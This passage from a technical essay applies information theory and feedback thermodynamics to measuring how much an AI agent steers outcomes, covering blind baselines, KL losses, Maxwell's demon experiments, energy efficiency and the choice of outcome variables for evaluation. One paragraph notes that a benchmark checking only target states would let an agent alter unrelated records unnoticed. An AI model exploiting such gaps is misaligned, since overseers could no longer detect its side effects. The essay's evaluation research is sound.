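The maximum over starting distributions can also make the theorem useless. In the shelf example, let Y be whether the package arrives. The sighted agent reduces entropy from 3 bits to 0.54, a reduction of 2.46 bits. If the package is never on shelf 1 but is equally likely to be on any of the other seven, a blind agent that always goes to shelf 1 fails every time. The outcome is then perfectly predictable, so entropy falls by log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. B is therefore larger than the sighted agent's reduction, and the theorem doesn't imply that the sighted agent can see.

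The bound is much tighter if Y is the package's final location, which is either the loading door or the shelf where it started. Going to a given shelf moves the package to the door if it started there and otherwise leaves it in place. Different starting shelves therefore still lead to different final locations, so B is zero. The sighted agent reduces entropy by 2.08 bits, so it must have at least that much information, which is close to the true 2.11 bits.

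B can also be negative, because in a chaotic system every available action may increase entropy. If each step increases it by at least λ bits, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to stop entropy from growing. Touchette and Lloyd apply this to the logistic map, a simple equation with chaotic behaviour. A known method stabilises the map by making small adjustments whenever the system comes near its target.

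### Steering towards a goal

If only entropy counts, a system that reliably fails does as well as one that reliably succeeds. *Proof Explained* therefore lists a version for expected utility among the open problems. So does *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, a call for applications from a research group that studies the theory of agents.

Simply replacing entropy with utility doesn't work. Expected utility is an average over pairs of states and actions, so it can't exceed the utility of the best pair. A blind policy that may choose its starting state can begin in that pair's state and take that pair's action. In the shelf example, it would put the package on shelf 1 and go to shelf 1. No sighted agent can do better, so the theorem would never imply that an agent needed any information.

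One of the group's fellows proved a different extension in 2026. It replaces entropy by the distance from a goal distribution g(y | x), which gives the probability that each outcome should have in each state. A policy's loss is

L(π) = Σ p(x) · KL(g(· | x) ‖ p_π(· | x))

where p_π(y | x) is how often the policy actually brings about outcome y in state x. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss is the average of −log₂ of the success probability. The goal can also be random, which suits a poker player who should bluff with some hands only some of the time.

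The theorem compares the agent with its blurred policy from the same start, so there is no maximum over starting distributions:

L(π̄) − L(π) ≤ I(X; A) + c · √L(π)

Choosing c = 0.59r + 1.25 is enough, where r is the root mean square of log₂ [1/p(x)], which is 3 for eight equally likely shelves. The proof begins by splitting the left side, for each state, into two parts:

KL(p_π ‖ p_π̄) + Σ [g(y | x) − p_π(y | x)] · log₂ [p_π(y | x) / p_π̄(y | x)]

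By the data-processing inequality, the first part averages at most I(X; A). The sum is zero if the agent meets its goal exactly and small if the agent comes close. It stays small partly because the blurred policy acts as the agent would in state x at least a fraction p(x) of the time, so no outcome can be more than 1/p(x) times as likely under the agent as under the blurred policy. The correction can't be dropped, because an agent can slightly miss a random goal in a way that happens to make its blurred policy look worse.

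The policy π̄ is blind, so L(π̄) is at least the best blind policy's loss, and the theorem still holds if we replace L(π̄) with that loss. If an agent always meets its goal, its information is at least the best blind policy's loss. For an agent that always fetches the package, this bound is the full 3 bits.

The newer theorem gives a useful bound in the following example, but the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not. It rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out suitably equipped, which it does 99% of the time whatever the weather. The best blind policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and has a loss of 1 bit. (Always taking it would have an infinite loss, since success would be impossible on dry days.) The agent's loss is 0.014 bits and the correction is 0.22, so the agent must have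 at least 0.76 bits of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives no useful bound because the blind policy of staying at home makes failure certain and so removes a full bit of entropy, more than the 0.92 bits the agent removes.

Or suppose a service has six equally likely faults and five possible repairs. The first repair fixes faults 1 and 2, the second fixes faults 2 and 3, and so on up to faults 5 and 6. An engineer always chooses a repair that works. The best blind policy picks the first, third or fifth repair with equal probability, which fixes each fault a third of the time, so its loss is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The engineer must therefore have at least 1.58 bits of information about the fault. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem implies a minimum of only 0.58 bits, because a blind policy can remove 2 bits of entropy by applying one repair to four equally likely faults that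 it never fixes.

The best blind policy is harder to find when there are many faults with different probabilities, but a simple procedure can find it. The procedure starts with all repairs equally likely and updates their probabilities in rounds. In each round, it divides each fault's probability by the chance that the current policy fixes that fault. It then multiplies each repair's probability by the sum of these ratios over the faults that repair fixes. In the example, the first round raises the first and last repairs from 20% to 25% and lowers the other three to 16.7%. After n rounds, the loss is at most log₂(number of repairs)/n bits above the minimum. An evaluator can therefore calculate how much information a task requires before testing any agent.

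### Unused information

None of these results holds in reverse. An agent can have plenty of information about a state that its actions can't affect, or it can use its information badly, like the agent that always goes one shelf too far.

Touchette and Lloyd give a less contrived example. A controller has to move an object to position zero. The object's position has a variance of 1, and the sensor adds noise with the same variance, so each reading carries half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the object back by the full reading, it cancels the position but adds the noise, and the final variance is still 1. If it moves the object back by half the reading, the final variance is 1/2, and the entropy is half a bit lower. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what the best policy that ignores the sensor would remove,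 divided by the controller's information. Both controllers have the same information, but the first has an efficiency of 0 and the second has an efficiency of 1.

Squared distance from the target is also a cost, and Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, derives a limit on it from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. When the position has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution,

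average cost ≥ (best blind cost) · 4^(−I)

so each bit of information can reduce the average squared distance at most fourfold. With half a bit, the controller can at best halve it, which is what moving back by half the reading achieves.

For general cost functions, Bania proves that the saving over the best blind policy is at most some function of the information, which starts at zero and never decreases. Any policy better than the best blind one must therefore use information, but the bound gives little indication of how much. Under stronger assumptions, the saving is at most a constant times the information. One of these assumptions, which Bania considers quite natural, is that information grows at least in proportion to a policy's distance from the blind policies.

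That assumption can fail if a policy may choose at random. Suppose an agent has to match a random bit and succeeds 51% of the time. It gains 0.01 over a blind guess using about 0.0003 bits of information, or about 35 units of gain per bit. At 50.1% the ratio is about 350, and it keeps growing as the success rate approaches 50%, so no constant bounds the gain per bit.

A square root works instead. For any utility between 0 and 1, the gain over the best blind policy is at most the total variation distance between the outcomes of the agent and its blurred policy. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation in terms of KL divergence, then gives

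gain ≤ √(½ · ln 2 · I(X; A)) ≈ 0.59 · √I(X; A)

For the agent that matches the bit 51% of the time, the limit is almost exactly the 0.01 it gains. For the sighted agent in the shelf example, the limit is 0.85 and the gain is 0.75. A very small amount of information can therefore noticeably affect a task score, so evaluators shouldn't ignore it.

### Wentworth's password

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was one. In this version of the question, the system receives a random goal, and the bits of optimisation are the most information about that goal that the system can encode in the outcome. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a random bit and 1 otherwise. A system that can't see the bit has no control over the outcome, but one that sees it can choose either value, so one bit of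 observation unlocks one bit of optimisation.

The conjecture is false. Suppose a computer records a million-bit message if it comes with the correct 50-bit password, which is chosen at random, and otherwise records only zeros. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it transmits at most about a billionth of a bit on average, while a system that knows the password can transmit all million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimisation, and a longer message would make this gain arbitrarily large.

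This is consistent with the inequality at the start of the section. Suppose an agent knows the password and always sends the same message. Its blurred policy sends that message with a randomly drawn password, so it succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between the two policies' outcomes is 50 bits, which equals the agent's information about the password. This is the agent's exercised steering. The million bits are its available steering, which measures how many different messages it could have sent.

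The million bits appear if the baseline is a random typist, who must type both the password and the message by chance. The divergence is then 1,000,050 bits, of which 50 come from information about the password and a million from the agent's habit of sending that message. If the agent instead receives a new message to send on every run, the message is part of the state, and the agent has 1,000,050 bits of information about the state as a whole. An evaluator who reports how much information an agent has therefore has to say whether the agent's instructions count as part of the state.

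A password also shows that a little information can greatly raise the success rate of an agent that usually fails. Suppose the agent learns the password on one run in a thousand and guesses on the others. Its success rate is a trillion times that of its blurred policy, although it has only about 0.04 bits of information on average. The rule that each bit at most doubles the chance of success applies to agents that always succeed, but an unreliable agent can far exceed that limit.

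*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* discusses what a system has to know, besides a password, to exploit it. A commenter gave the example of a thief who steals a rich player's account in an online game. The 40-bit password is of little use if the thief doesn't know how the game works. The post agrees that knowledge of the rules counts, and models the world as a long string of bits with reversible rules, like the laws of physics. One such rule compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. Describing it takes four addresses for each bit the system wants to change.

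In a world of a billion bits, an address takes 30 bits, and describing a separate rule for each of a million message bits takes 120 million bits. By this count, the knowledge the system needs exceeds the optimisation it performs. But the rules can be very regular, and a single instruction to swap one whole block for another takes only about 140 bits. The post concludes that there is no strict limit on what an observation can unlock, but that the world must already be set up like a lock. It leaves open whether lock-like rules would ever arise without a designer.

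### Several steps

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers a single action, and *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* still listed an extension to several steps as a project. One can apply the theorem to each step and add up the results:

total reduction ≤ (number of steps) · B + Σ I(X_t; A_t)

This is true but often weak, because it counts the same information repeatedly. An agent that looks up the package's shelf number once and enters it on ten successive steps gets credit for 30 bits, although it never learned more than 3. It also recounts, at every step, any entropy that blind policies can remove.

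Comparing the agent with the best blind sequence of actions from the actual start avoids the repeated B, but Bania points out that the inequality then holds for at least one strategy and can fail for others, because the sum leaves out how the current action depends on earlier measurements. Bania calls the multi-step version very weak.

Touchette and Lloyd suggest counting only the new information at each step, which is the mutual information between the state and the current action, given all earlier actions. The agent that enters the shelf's number ten times then gets 3 bits for the first entry and none for the rest. But the entropies must also be conditional on the earlier actions, so the result limits the uncertainty of an observer who has followed everything the agent did. That uncertainty can be much lower than the uncertainty of somebody who sees only the outcome.

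### Knowing how the world works

All of this concerns information about the state in a given run. An agent also has to know what its actions do, and the agent that always goes one shelf too far may be wrong about that. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an agent's policy reveals about the rules of its world.

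They consider a world with n states and m possible actions in each. Its rules are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after each action. An observer knows nothing about these probabilities, and treats all possible sets of them as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy earns the most reward, where the reward depends only on the states the agent visits. Harwood and colleagues prove that this tells the observer exactly

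n · log₂ m bits

about the world, whatever the reward, provided it isn't the same in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the policy carries 20 bits.

The proof counts deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ of them. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions in every state where they differ turns each world in which one is best into a world in which the other is best. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of worlds. Ties don't affect this, because the chance that two policies earn exactly the same reward in a randomly drawn world is zero. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible worlds to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original set, which provides n · log₂ m bits of information.

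The result holds whether the agent maximises its reward over a fixed period, its average reward over an unlimited one, or a sum in which later rewards count for less. (If the period is a single step, every state must be a possible start.) It also holds if the observer considers some worlds more likely than others, as long as the observer's expectations don't depend on how the actions are labelled.

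Like mutual information about the state, these bits don't distinguish steering toward high reward from steering away from it. The policy that earns the least reward also carries 20 bits, because it is the best policy for the opposite reward. The bits also don't measure how much the right choices matter. The right action in one rarely visited state accounts for 2 of the 20 bits, but an agent that gets it wrong may lose almost no reward.

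Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random, none of which is true of a typical language-model agent.

Specifying a world with 10 states and 4 actions takes 360 separate probabilities, so twenty bits are also a small part of what there is to know about it. An agent with a single goal doesn't need to know most of these probabilities. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that an agent that can pursue many different goals, each taking several steps, must have learned a model that predicts its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. Harwood and colleagues find the goals in this proof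 somewhat unnatural, since they include tasks such as making a particular transition a set number of times.

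## What does the physics of feedback control add?

Physicists found a similar limit on what information can achieve. It restricts how much work, measured in joules, someone can extract by using information. Experimenters have tested it on single particles and electrons.

### Maxwell's demon and the cost of forgetting

James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, who guards a small door in a wall that divides a box of gas. In a simple version from Daniel C's post on the thermodynamics of optimisation, the demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the left and closes it when one approaches from the right. Eventually all the gas is on the right, where it could push a piston. The demon seems to get work out of gas at a single temperature with no other change, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

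In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule. Sagawa and Ueda (2007) describe his engine in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*. A demon divides a box into two equal halves and finds out which one holds the molecule. If the molecule is in the right half, the demon removes the left half and moves the right half into its place. The molecule then slowly pushes the wall outwards until it has the whole volume again. This delivers kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree). At 300 K, or 27 °C, one bit therefore yields about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting an apple by a metre would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

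Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, recount the search for what offsets the work the engine delivers. Szilard and others suspected the measurement, but Charles Bennett showed that measuring needn't take any work. That left the demon's memory, which holds one bit after each cycle and must be erased before the next. Rolf Landauer had argued in 1961 that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is exactly what the engine delivers, so at best the demon gains no net work.

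Erasing the demon's memory releases heat because the laws of physics are reversible, which means different pasts can't lead to exactly the same present. As Daniel C points out, a molecule on the right may have started there or come through the door. The gas looks the same either way, so the demon's memory must record which happened. Erasing that record moves the difference into the surroundings as heat.

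Jun and colleagues tested Landauer's figure with a plastic bead 200 nanometres wide, floating in water. A camera tracked the bead, and electrodes pushed it as if it sat in one of two valleys separated by a ridge. The valley it occupied stored one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge and removed the tilt, which left the bead on the right wherever it had started. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, in line with Landauer's 0.69 kT. The same cycle without the tilt, which erases nothing, took 0.05 kT. Some individual erasures took less work than Landauer's minimum, which limits only the average. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, measured heat instead of work and found that it approached the same limit as the cycles got longer.

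### The second law with feedback

Sagawa and Ueda extended the second law to any system that somebody measures and then acts on. With information in bits,

extracted work ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 · I

Free energy, F, is the energy a system can deliver as work at a constant temperature. If F changes by ΔF, the most work available without a measurement is −ΔF. I is the mutual information between the system's state and the measurement result. In Szilard's engine, the box ends in the same state it began in, so ΔF is zero and the one bit of information accounts for all the work.

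The shelf example fits too, if the shelves are eight equal compartments of a box with movable walls and the package is a molecule. The sighted agent identifies the right compartment 7 times in 8. Its best strategy is to let that compartment grow to 7/8 of the box, which squeezes each of the others to 1/56. When a molecule's compartment grows from volume V₁ to V₂, it delivers kT ln(V₂/V₁) of work. If the agent is right, the molecule's compartment grows sevenfold. If it is wrong, the compartment shrinks sevenfold, and the agent has to supply the work. In units of kT ln 2, the average is

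(7/8) log₂ 7 + (1/8) log₂ (1/7) = 2.11

This equals both the agent's information and its KL divergence from the random chooser on success, so the agent reaches the limit exactly and extracts 6.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

The second law concerns averages, but a result by Christopher Jarzynski covers the whole spread of results from run to run. If W is the work done on the system (negative when the system delivers work), then ⟨e^(−(W − ΔF)/kT)⟩ = 1, where the angle brackets stand for an average over many runs. The ordinary second law follows from this. Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Generalized Jarzynski Equality under Nonequilibrium Feedback Control*, added information to the exponent:

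⟨e^(−(W − ΔF)/kT − i)⟩ = 1

Here i is the information from a single run, ln [p(reading | state) / p(reading)], which is negative when the reading is misleading. In the compartment example, W is −kT ln 7 and i is ln 7 when the agent is right. Both change sign when it is wrong, so the exponent is zero in every run.

The proof works by cancellation. The probability of a run is the probability of the system's path, given how the controller responds to the reading, times p(reading | state). For a given response, e^(−(W − ΔF)/kT) is the probability of the reversed path divided by that of the forward path, and e^(−i) is p(reading) / p(reading | state). Multiplying these three quantities leaves the probability of the reversed path times p(reading), which sums to one over all paths and readings.

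Leaving the information out of the exponent gives a number that Sagawa and Ueda call γ:

⟨e^(−(W − ΔF)/kT)⟩ = γ

An experimenter can measure γ separately by running the response to each reading backwards and recording how often a measurement then gives the same reading. γ is the sum of these probabilities over all readings, which is 1 without feedback and 2 for Szilard's engine. Unlike the information, which depends only on the measurement, γ also depends on how the controller responds.

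The table applies this to the four policies from the start, each of which lets its chosen compartment grow to 7/8 of the box.

| Policy | Information | Work extracted (units of kT ln 2) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0 | −2.11 | 1 |
| Sighted, errors spread evenly | 2.11 bits | 2.11 | 6.14 |
| Sighted, errors always one to the right | 2.46 bits | 2.11 | 6.14 |
| Always one to the right | 3 bits | −2.81 | 0.14 |

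The agent in the bottom row has the most information and loses the most work, and its γ is below 1. A blind agent could do better by leaving the walls alone. But γ above 1 doesn't guarantee a net gain in work. Sagawa and Ueda give the example of a controller that uses noisy readings to move a particle to the right. Its γ is always above 1, but when the noise is strong, it has to put in more work than it gets out.

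### Tests on beads and electrons

*Information heat engine* (Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, 2010) describes the first engine of Szilard's type to be built. An electric field acted on a rotating particle like a spiral staircase, with steps low enough that random jostling sometimes carried the particle up. Every 44 milliseconds, a computer checked the particle's position. If the particle had moved far enough up, which happened in about 6% of cycles, the computer switched the field to keep it from slipping back.

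The measurement supplied 0.32 bits per cycle, enough to yield at most 0.22 kT of free energy. The particle gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the work done on it, or 28% of that limit. When the computer reacted too slowly, the particle moved down the staircase-shaped potential. Its average free energy gain then no longer exceeded the work done on it, as the ordinary second law requires, but the data still violated Jarzynski's original equality and satisfied the version with γ.

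Testing the version of the equality with information in the exponent required a measurement with a controllable error rate. Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental study of mutual information in a Maxwell Demon*, used an electron that could sit on either of two metal islands, a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. After reading the electron's position, they quickly lowered the energy of the island where it seemed to be, then slowly brought the islands back level. By filtering out less of the detector's noise, they raised the error rate from 2% to 13%, which reduced the information from 0.86 to 0.44 bits. The equality held throughout this range, within experimental accuracy. The work extracted approached 0.7 kT ln 2 as errors became rare. Some of the shortfall from kT ln 2 came from a delay of about 15 milliseconds, during which the electron had a 4% chance of changing islands.

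In these experiments, a laboratory full of equipment acted as the demon and used far more energy than it gained. *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator* (2015) describes a demon small enough to include in the energy accounting, a second single-electron device on the same circuit. As the demon lowered the system's entropy, it warmed up. Even recent experiments don't always complete the cycle. In *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine*, Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an engine on a single calcium ion, but calculated the energy needed to reset the controller's memory instead of resetting it.

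### Measuring the same thing twice

A controller that measures repeatedly may learn little from each new reading. Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, worked out how much the system's entropy falls over M steps because of the information used:

entropy reduction = Σ I(X_k; A_k | A₁, …, A_(k−1)), summed from k = 1 to M

X_k is the system's state at step k, and A_k is the controller's action. Each term measures only what the latest action reveals beyond earlier actions, as Touchette and Lloyd had suggested for control in general. In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control*, Sagawa and Ueda (2011) also extended their equalities to repeated measurements.

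In Cao and Feito's example, a particle hops along a line while a force pulls it to the left. Each time it hops to the right, the controller raises a barrier behind it. If each hop to the right stores kT of energy, the particle hops right on 27% of steps, so the system stores an average of 0.27 kT per step. The controller's actions carry 0.84 bits of new information per step, which is enough to store up to 0.58 kT, so the efficiency is at most 46%. A schedule that raised the barriers without regard to the particle's position couldn't move it against the force at all.

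A related quantity, transfer entropy, looks at the agent's memory. In the notation used here, with M_t for the memory at time t, it is

I(X_t; M_(t+1) | M_t)

Transfer entropy from the environment to the agent is the information that the agent's next memory state contains about the environment beyond what its current memory explains. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use it to measure the information a system acquires over time.

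Transfer entropy and Cao and Feito's count can disagree. Suppose an agent looks up the package's shelf number, enters it, forgets it, and repeats this ten times. The transfer entropy is 30 bits, because the agent relearns the number each time. Cao and Feito's count is 3 bits. An evaluator who wants to know how much the agent can steer the package should use the smaller figure.

Erasing all ten copies would also take less energy than it seems. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) describes Wojciech Zurek's result that a demon can compress its records before erasing them, and that the compression can in principle be done without using energy. The minimum energy needed for erasure then depends on the compressed length, which is little more than 3 bits here.

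Algorithmic thermodynamics develops this idea by defining the entropy of a single state as, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Daniel C argues that under this definition an agent's capacity to optimise is an objective fact, whereas ordinary entropy depends on the probabilities someone assigns to states. An agent can lower the entropy of part of the world by releasing heat, filling its memory, or using what it already knows. For example, an agent that already knows where a package is can move it to a standard place without adding to the entropy of its memory. The theory is hard to apply to an evaluation because no procedure can find the shortest program for every state.

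### The parallel with steering

The physics of feedback matches the measurement of steering almost line by line.

| Feedback in physics | Steering |
|---|---|
| Work available without measuring, −ΔF | Result of the best blind policy |
| Work beyond −ΔF | Improvement over the blind policy |
| At most kT ln 2 of extra work per bit | Information limits the improvement |
| Information that yields no work | Information that the agent doesn't use |
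| Heat from erasing the memory | No counterpart |

The limit that information places on improvement depends on how improvement is measured. Cao and Feito discuss particles on a saw-toothed energy landscape that a controller switches on and off. The feedback controller's advantage in particle speed is at most proportional to the square root of the information per step, while its advantage in power is at most proportional to the information. The square-root limit has the same form as the previous section's limit on gains in a task score. Cao and Feito list finding general limits of this kind as an open problem.

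### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the blind baseline to define meaningful information. They scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings, then measure how much worse the system does at staying in existence. Birds that have hidden food can't find their stores after being moved to random forests, so more of them die. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster than before, and a hurricane persists about as well over any other stretch of warm ocean. The information that birds have about their surroundings therefore has a high value, while the information that rocks and hurricanes have is of low value.

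The difference in survival measures how much the information helps the system survive, but not which part of it helps. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble the information partially, by merging states of the environment that the system could previously tell apart. The semantic information is the least information the system can keep and still survive as well as before.

They test this on a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which has food. The agent knows which one, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat from the place next to the food, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the middle three places. Merging them leaves 1.37 bits, or 59% of the original. Scrambling all of this information raises the agent's entropy after five steps by 22.1 bits, because an agent that doesn't eat in time enters a disordered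 "death" state. In a variant where the agent moves away from the food, the value of its information is negative.

An evaluator could do the same with task success in place of survival. For example, if a language-model agent reads a customer's whole file before deciding on a refund, the evaluator could swap parts of the file between customers. If swapping a part doesn't affect the outcome, that part doesn't contribute to the agent's steering of that outcome.

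### Where the parallel fails

The minimum energy needed to acquire a bit is the same for every bit, but bits can differ enormously in how useful they are to an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules in one of two places, and an agent with time to visit only one. A single bit tells the agent where to go. Without that bit, it misses the hamburger half the time and gets 500,000 fewer joules on average, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ times the minimum energy needed to acquire the bit.

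This doesn't violate Sagawa and Ueda's limit, because the energy comes from the hamburger and is therefore part of −ΔF. But it shows that −ΔF is a poor stand-in for a blind policy. −ΔF is the most work that thermodynamics allows without a measurement, and a blind agent may extract far less. If we measure steering as the KL divergence between the agent's success rate and a blind agent's, it is one bit however much energy the hamburger contains.

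Goals also needn't have low entropy. An agent whose goal is to shuffle a new deck of cards succeeds by raising the entropy of their order from zero to 226 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as their measure of survival, partly because a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in one of the few states where it can function. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure wouldn't necessarily change if one became the other. The probability of being in a viable state would be a more direct measure, but someone would have to specify the viable states, and doing that for even a bacterium is extremely hard.

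A model's electricity use also doesn't indicate how much it steers. The same model can send the same messages on efficient or wasteful hardware. A one-word reply that approves a merger may change far more than a long report that nobody reads. At Landauer's limit, a kilowatt-hour is enough to erase about 1.3 × 10²⁷ bits, so the limit is far too loose to constrain any real agent. Chattopadhyay treats Maxwell's demon as the extreme case of rare-valid lift, before counting the energy needed to run it. A demon that gathers 100 molecules in one half of a box achieves a lift of about 10³⁰, but the minimum energy needed to erase its 100 bits is only 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

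Even where the limit is tight, it is a ceiling and not a measurement: Toyabe and colleagues' particle reached only 28% of it.

### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, nevertheless propose reporting information and energy together, as a measure of efficiency. They suggest one ratio for learning and one for control:

learning efficiency = I(memory afterwards; environment | memory before) / energy used

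control efficiency = max over p(a) of I(actions; later observations) / expected energy cost of the actions

An agent that considers eight shelves equally likely to hold the package gains 3 bits of information by learning which one does. If this takes one joule, its learning efficiency is 3 bits per joule. Landauer's principle suggests a benchmark of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K for a system that reuses its memory. Takahashi and Hayashi say that present AI training is many orders of magnitude less efficient.

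The ratio for control is empowerment per unit of energy, so it measures how much a system could steer rather than how much it does. It also needs its own baseline, because a machine uses energy even when idle. Suppose a robot uses 100 joules while waiting and one more to choose reliably between two outcomes. It scores 1 bit per joule if the evaluator counts only the extra energy, but about 0.01 if all the energy counts. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting both figures and stating what the robot does when it "does nothing".

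They also prove that an agent can gain information while releasing arbitrarily little heat. Suppose the environment contains a string of n random bits, and the agent has n bits of blank memory, all set to 0. The agent flips each memory bit whose counterpart in the environment is 1, so its memory becomes a copy of the string. Repeating this would restore the blank memory, so the operation is reversible and can release as little heat as one likes if done slowly enough. The agent gains n bits either way, so the number of bits gained per joule of heat has no upper limit.

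The missing energy was used to prepare the agent's blank memory. If the evaluator includes that energy, and the agent has to reuse its memory, Landauer's benchmark applies again. Two laboratories could therefore test the same robot and report very different efficiencies because only one of them counted the energy needed to clear its memory.

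## Which outcomes should be measured?

Even after choosing a measure and a baseline policy, an evaluator can get almost any score from the same runs, depending on which outcomes they record. Suppose the agent in the shelf example is a robot that passes ten pillars on its way to a shelf and can pass each one on either side without losing time. The sighted agent always keeps left, while the random chooser tosses a coin at each pillar. As before, the sighted agent always leaves the loading door open, and the random chooser does so half the time.

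| Outcome variable | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Which shelf the robot visits | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the package arrives | 0.75 | 2.11 bits |
| Arrival, and whether the door is open | 0.81 | 3.11 bits |
| Arrival, and the path round the pillars | 0.999 | 12.11 bits |
| Arrival, and the software's name in the robot's log | 1 | infinite |

Each pillar adds one bit, so a warehouse with 100 pillars would raise the score to 102.11 bits even though no more packages would arrive. The log entry makes the score infinite because the two policies never write the same name.

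### Merging outcomes

An evaluator who records only arrival treats all the paths that end in a delivery as one outcome. Merging outcomes removes the part of the KL divergence that comes from differences within the merged group, as with the trolley's bays. Merging can lower the score but never raise it, and it leaves the score unchanged only if the agent changes the probabilities of all the merged outcomes by the same factor. For example, suppose the evaluator records where the robot goes relative to the package. If the sighted agent's errors are evenly spread, each wrong position is a seventh as likely as under the random chooser, so merging all seven into "no package" leaves the score at 2.11 bits. If its errors are always one shelf to the right, that position is as likely as under the random chooser and the other six never occur, so merging the seven wrong positions lowers the score from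 2.46 bits to 2.11.

The score for a coarse variable is a lower bound on the score for any finer version of it. Chattopadhyay requires evaluators to fix the level of description and the resolution before measuring, and regards these choices as conditions for a meaningful measurement rather than defects.

A variable can also miss steering because it leaves out what the agent was responding to. The shelf the robot visits scores zero by itself, but 2.11 bits when measured together with the package's shelf. MacDermott and colleagues similarly argue that the goal-directedness of an agent that follows instructions shows fully only if the instruction is one of the variables that the goals may concern.

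One practical approach is to record every change and list which ones to ignore. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and compares the complete database before and after each of 224 tasks. Any change the task doesn't require counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task, unless the change is to a field on a list of exceptions, such as the time of the last update. Pysklo and colleagues point out that τ-bench checks only the target state, so an agent could alter an unrelated record unnoticed.

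When an AI system is tested in a sandbox on a copied database, nothing else changes the data, so the starting state is also what the database would contain if the system had done nothing. Listing what to ignore seems safer than listing what to watch, because a forgotten item then causes a false alarm instead of a missed effect. Measuring the system's effects is harder outside a sandbox, where many things change on their own.

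### When to measure

Some effects fade over time while others grow. Suppose the robot stops work and leaves the door as it is. Each hour the door is open, a thief has a 10% chance of getting in, and at the end of the hour a guard has a 50% chance of closing the door. At first, the sighted agent's door is 50 percentage points more likely to be open than the random chooser's. That gap falls to 25 points after one hour and 1.6 after five. Meanwhile, the gap in the chance that a theft has occurred grows from zero to 5 points after one hour and 8.9 after five.

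This growth has a limit. Once both policies have stopped acting, the environment develops by the same rules in both sets of runs. The data-processing inequality then implies that the KL divergence for the complete state of the environment can't increase. A later effect on theft must already be present in some earlier variable, here the door. (If the agent keeps acting, the divergence can keep growing.)

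In principle, then, an evaluator could measure everything as soon as the agent stops. But the path round the pillars would then contribute ten bits and the door only one, even though nothing later depends on the path. Measuring later helps show which differences have consequences.

Some effects may occur after the evaluator stops measuring, however long the evaluator waits. For example, an agent that schedules a payment for the day after the test doesn't change the payments made during the test. The evaluator can catch this by also recording scheduled payments, but only if they think to do so. Naiff and Goel raise this problem for penalties that cover only a fixed number of future steps. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers measuring once the environment has settled, and notes that the criterion for "settled" is another free choice.

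### Paired runs and distributions

An evaluator can compare pairs of runs that share starting conditions and random numbers but differ in policy, or compare the distributions of outcomes over many runs. In a chaotic environment the two methods can disagree completely. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018), in *Seeding Chaos*, found that any difference between two weather simulations sent tiny changes through all the model's variables at many times the speed of sound.

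Something similar can happen in an ordinary test environment. Suppose a simulated shop determines all its chance events from one list of random numbers, and each of 100 customers buys something with a probability of one half. If the tested agent uses one more number than the baseline, every later customer gets a different number, and about 50 customers behave differently in a typical pair of runs. Each customer still buys half the time, so the distributions are identical and the KL divergence is zero. Giving each customer a separate list would fix the problem here.

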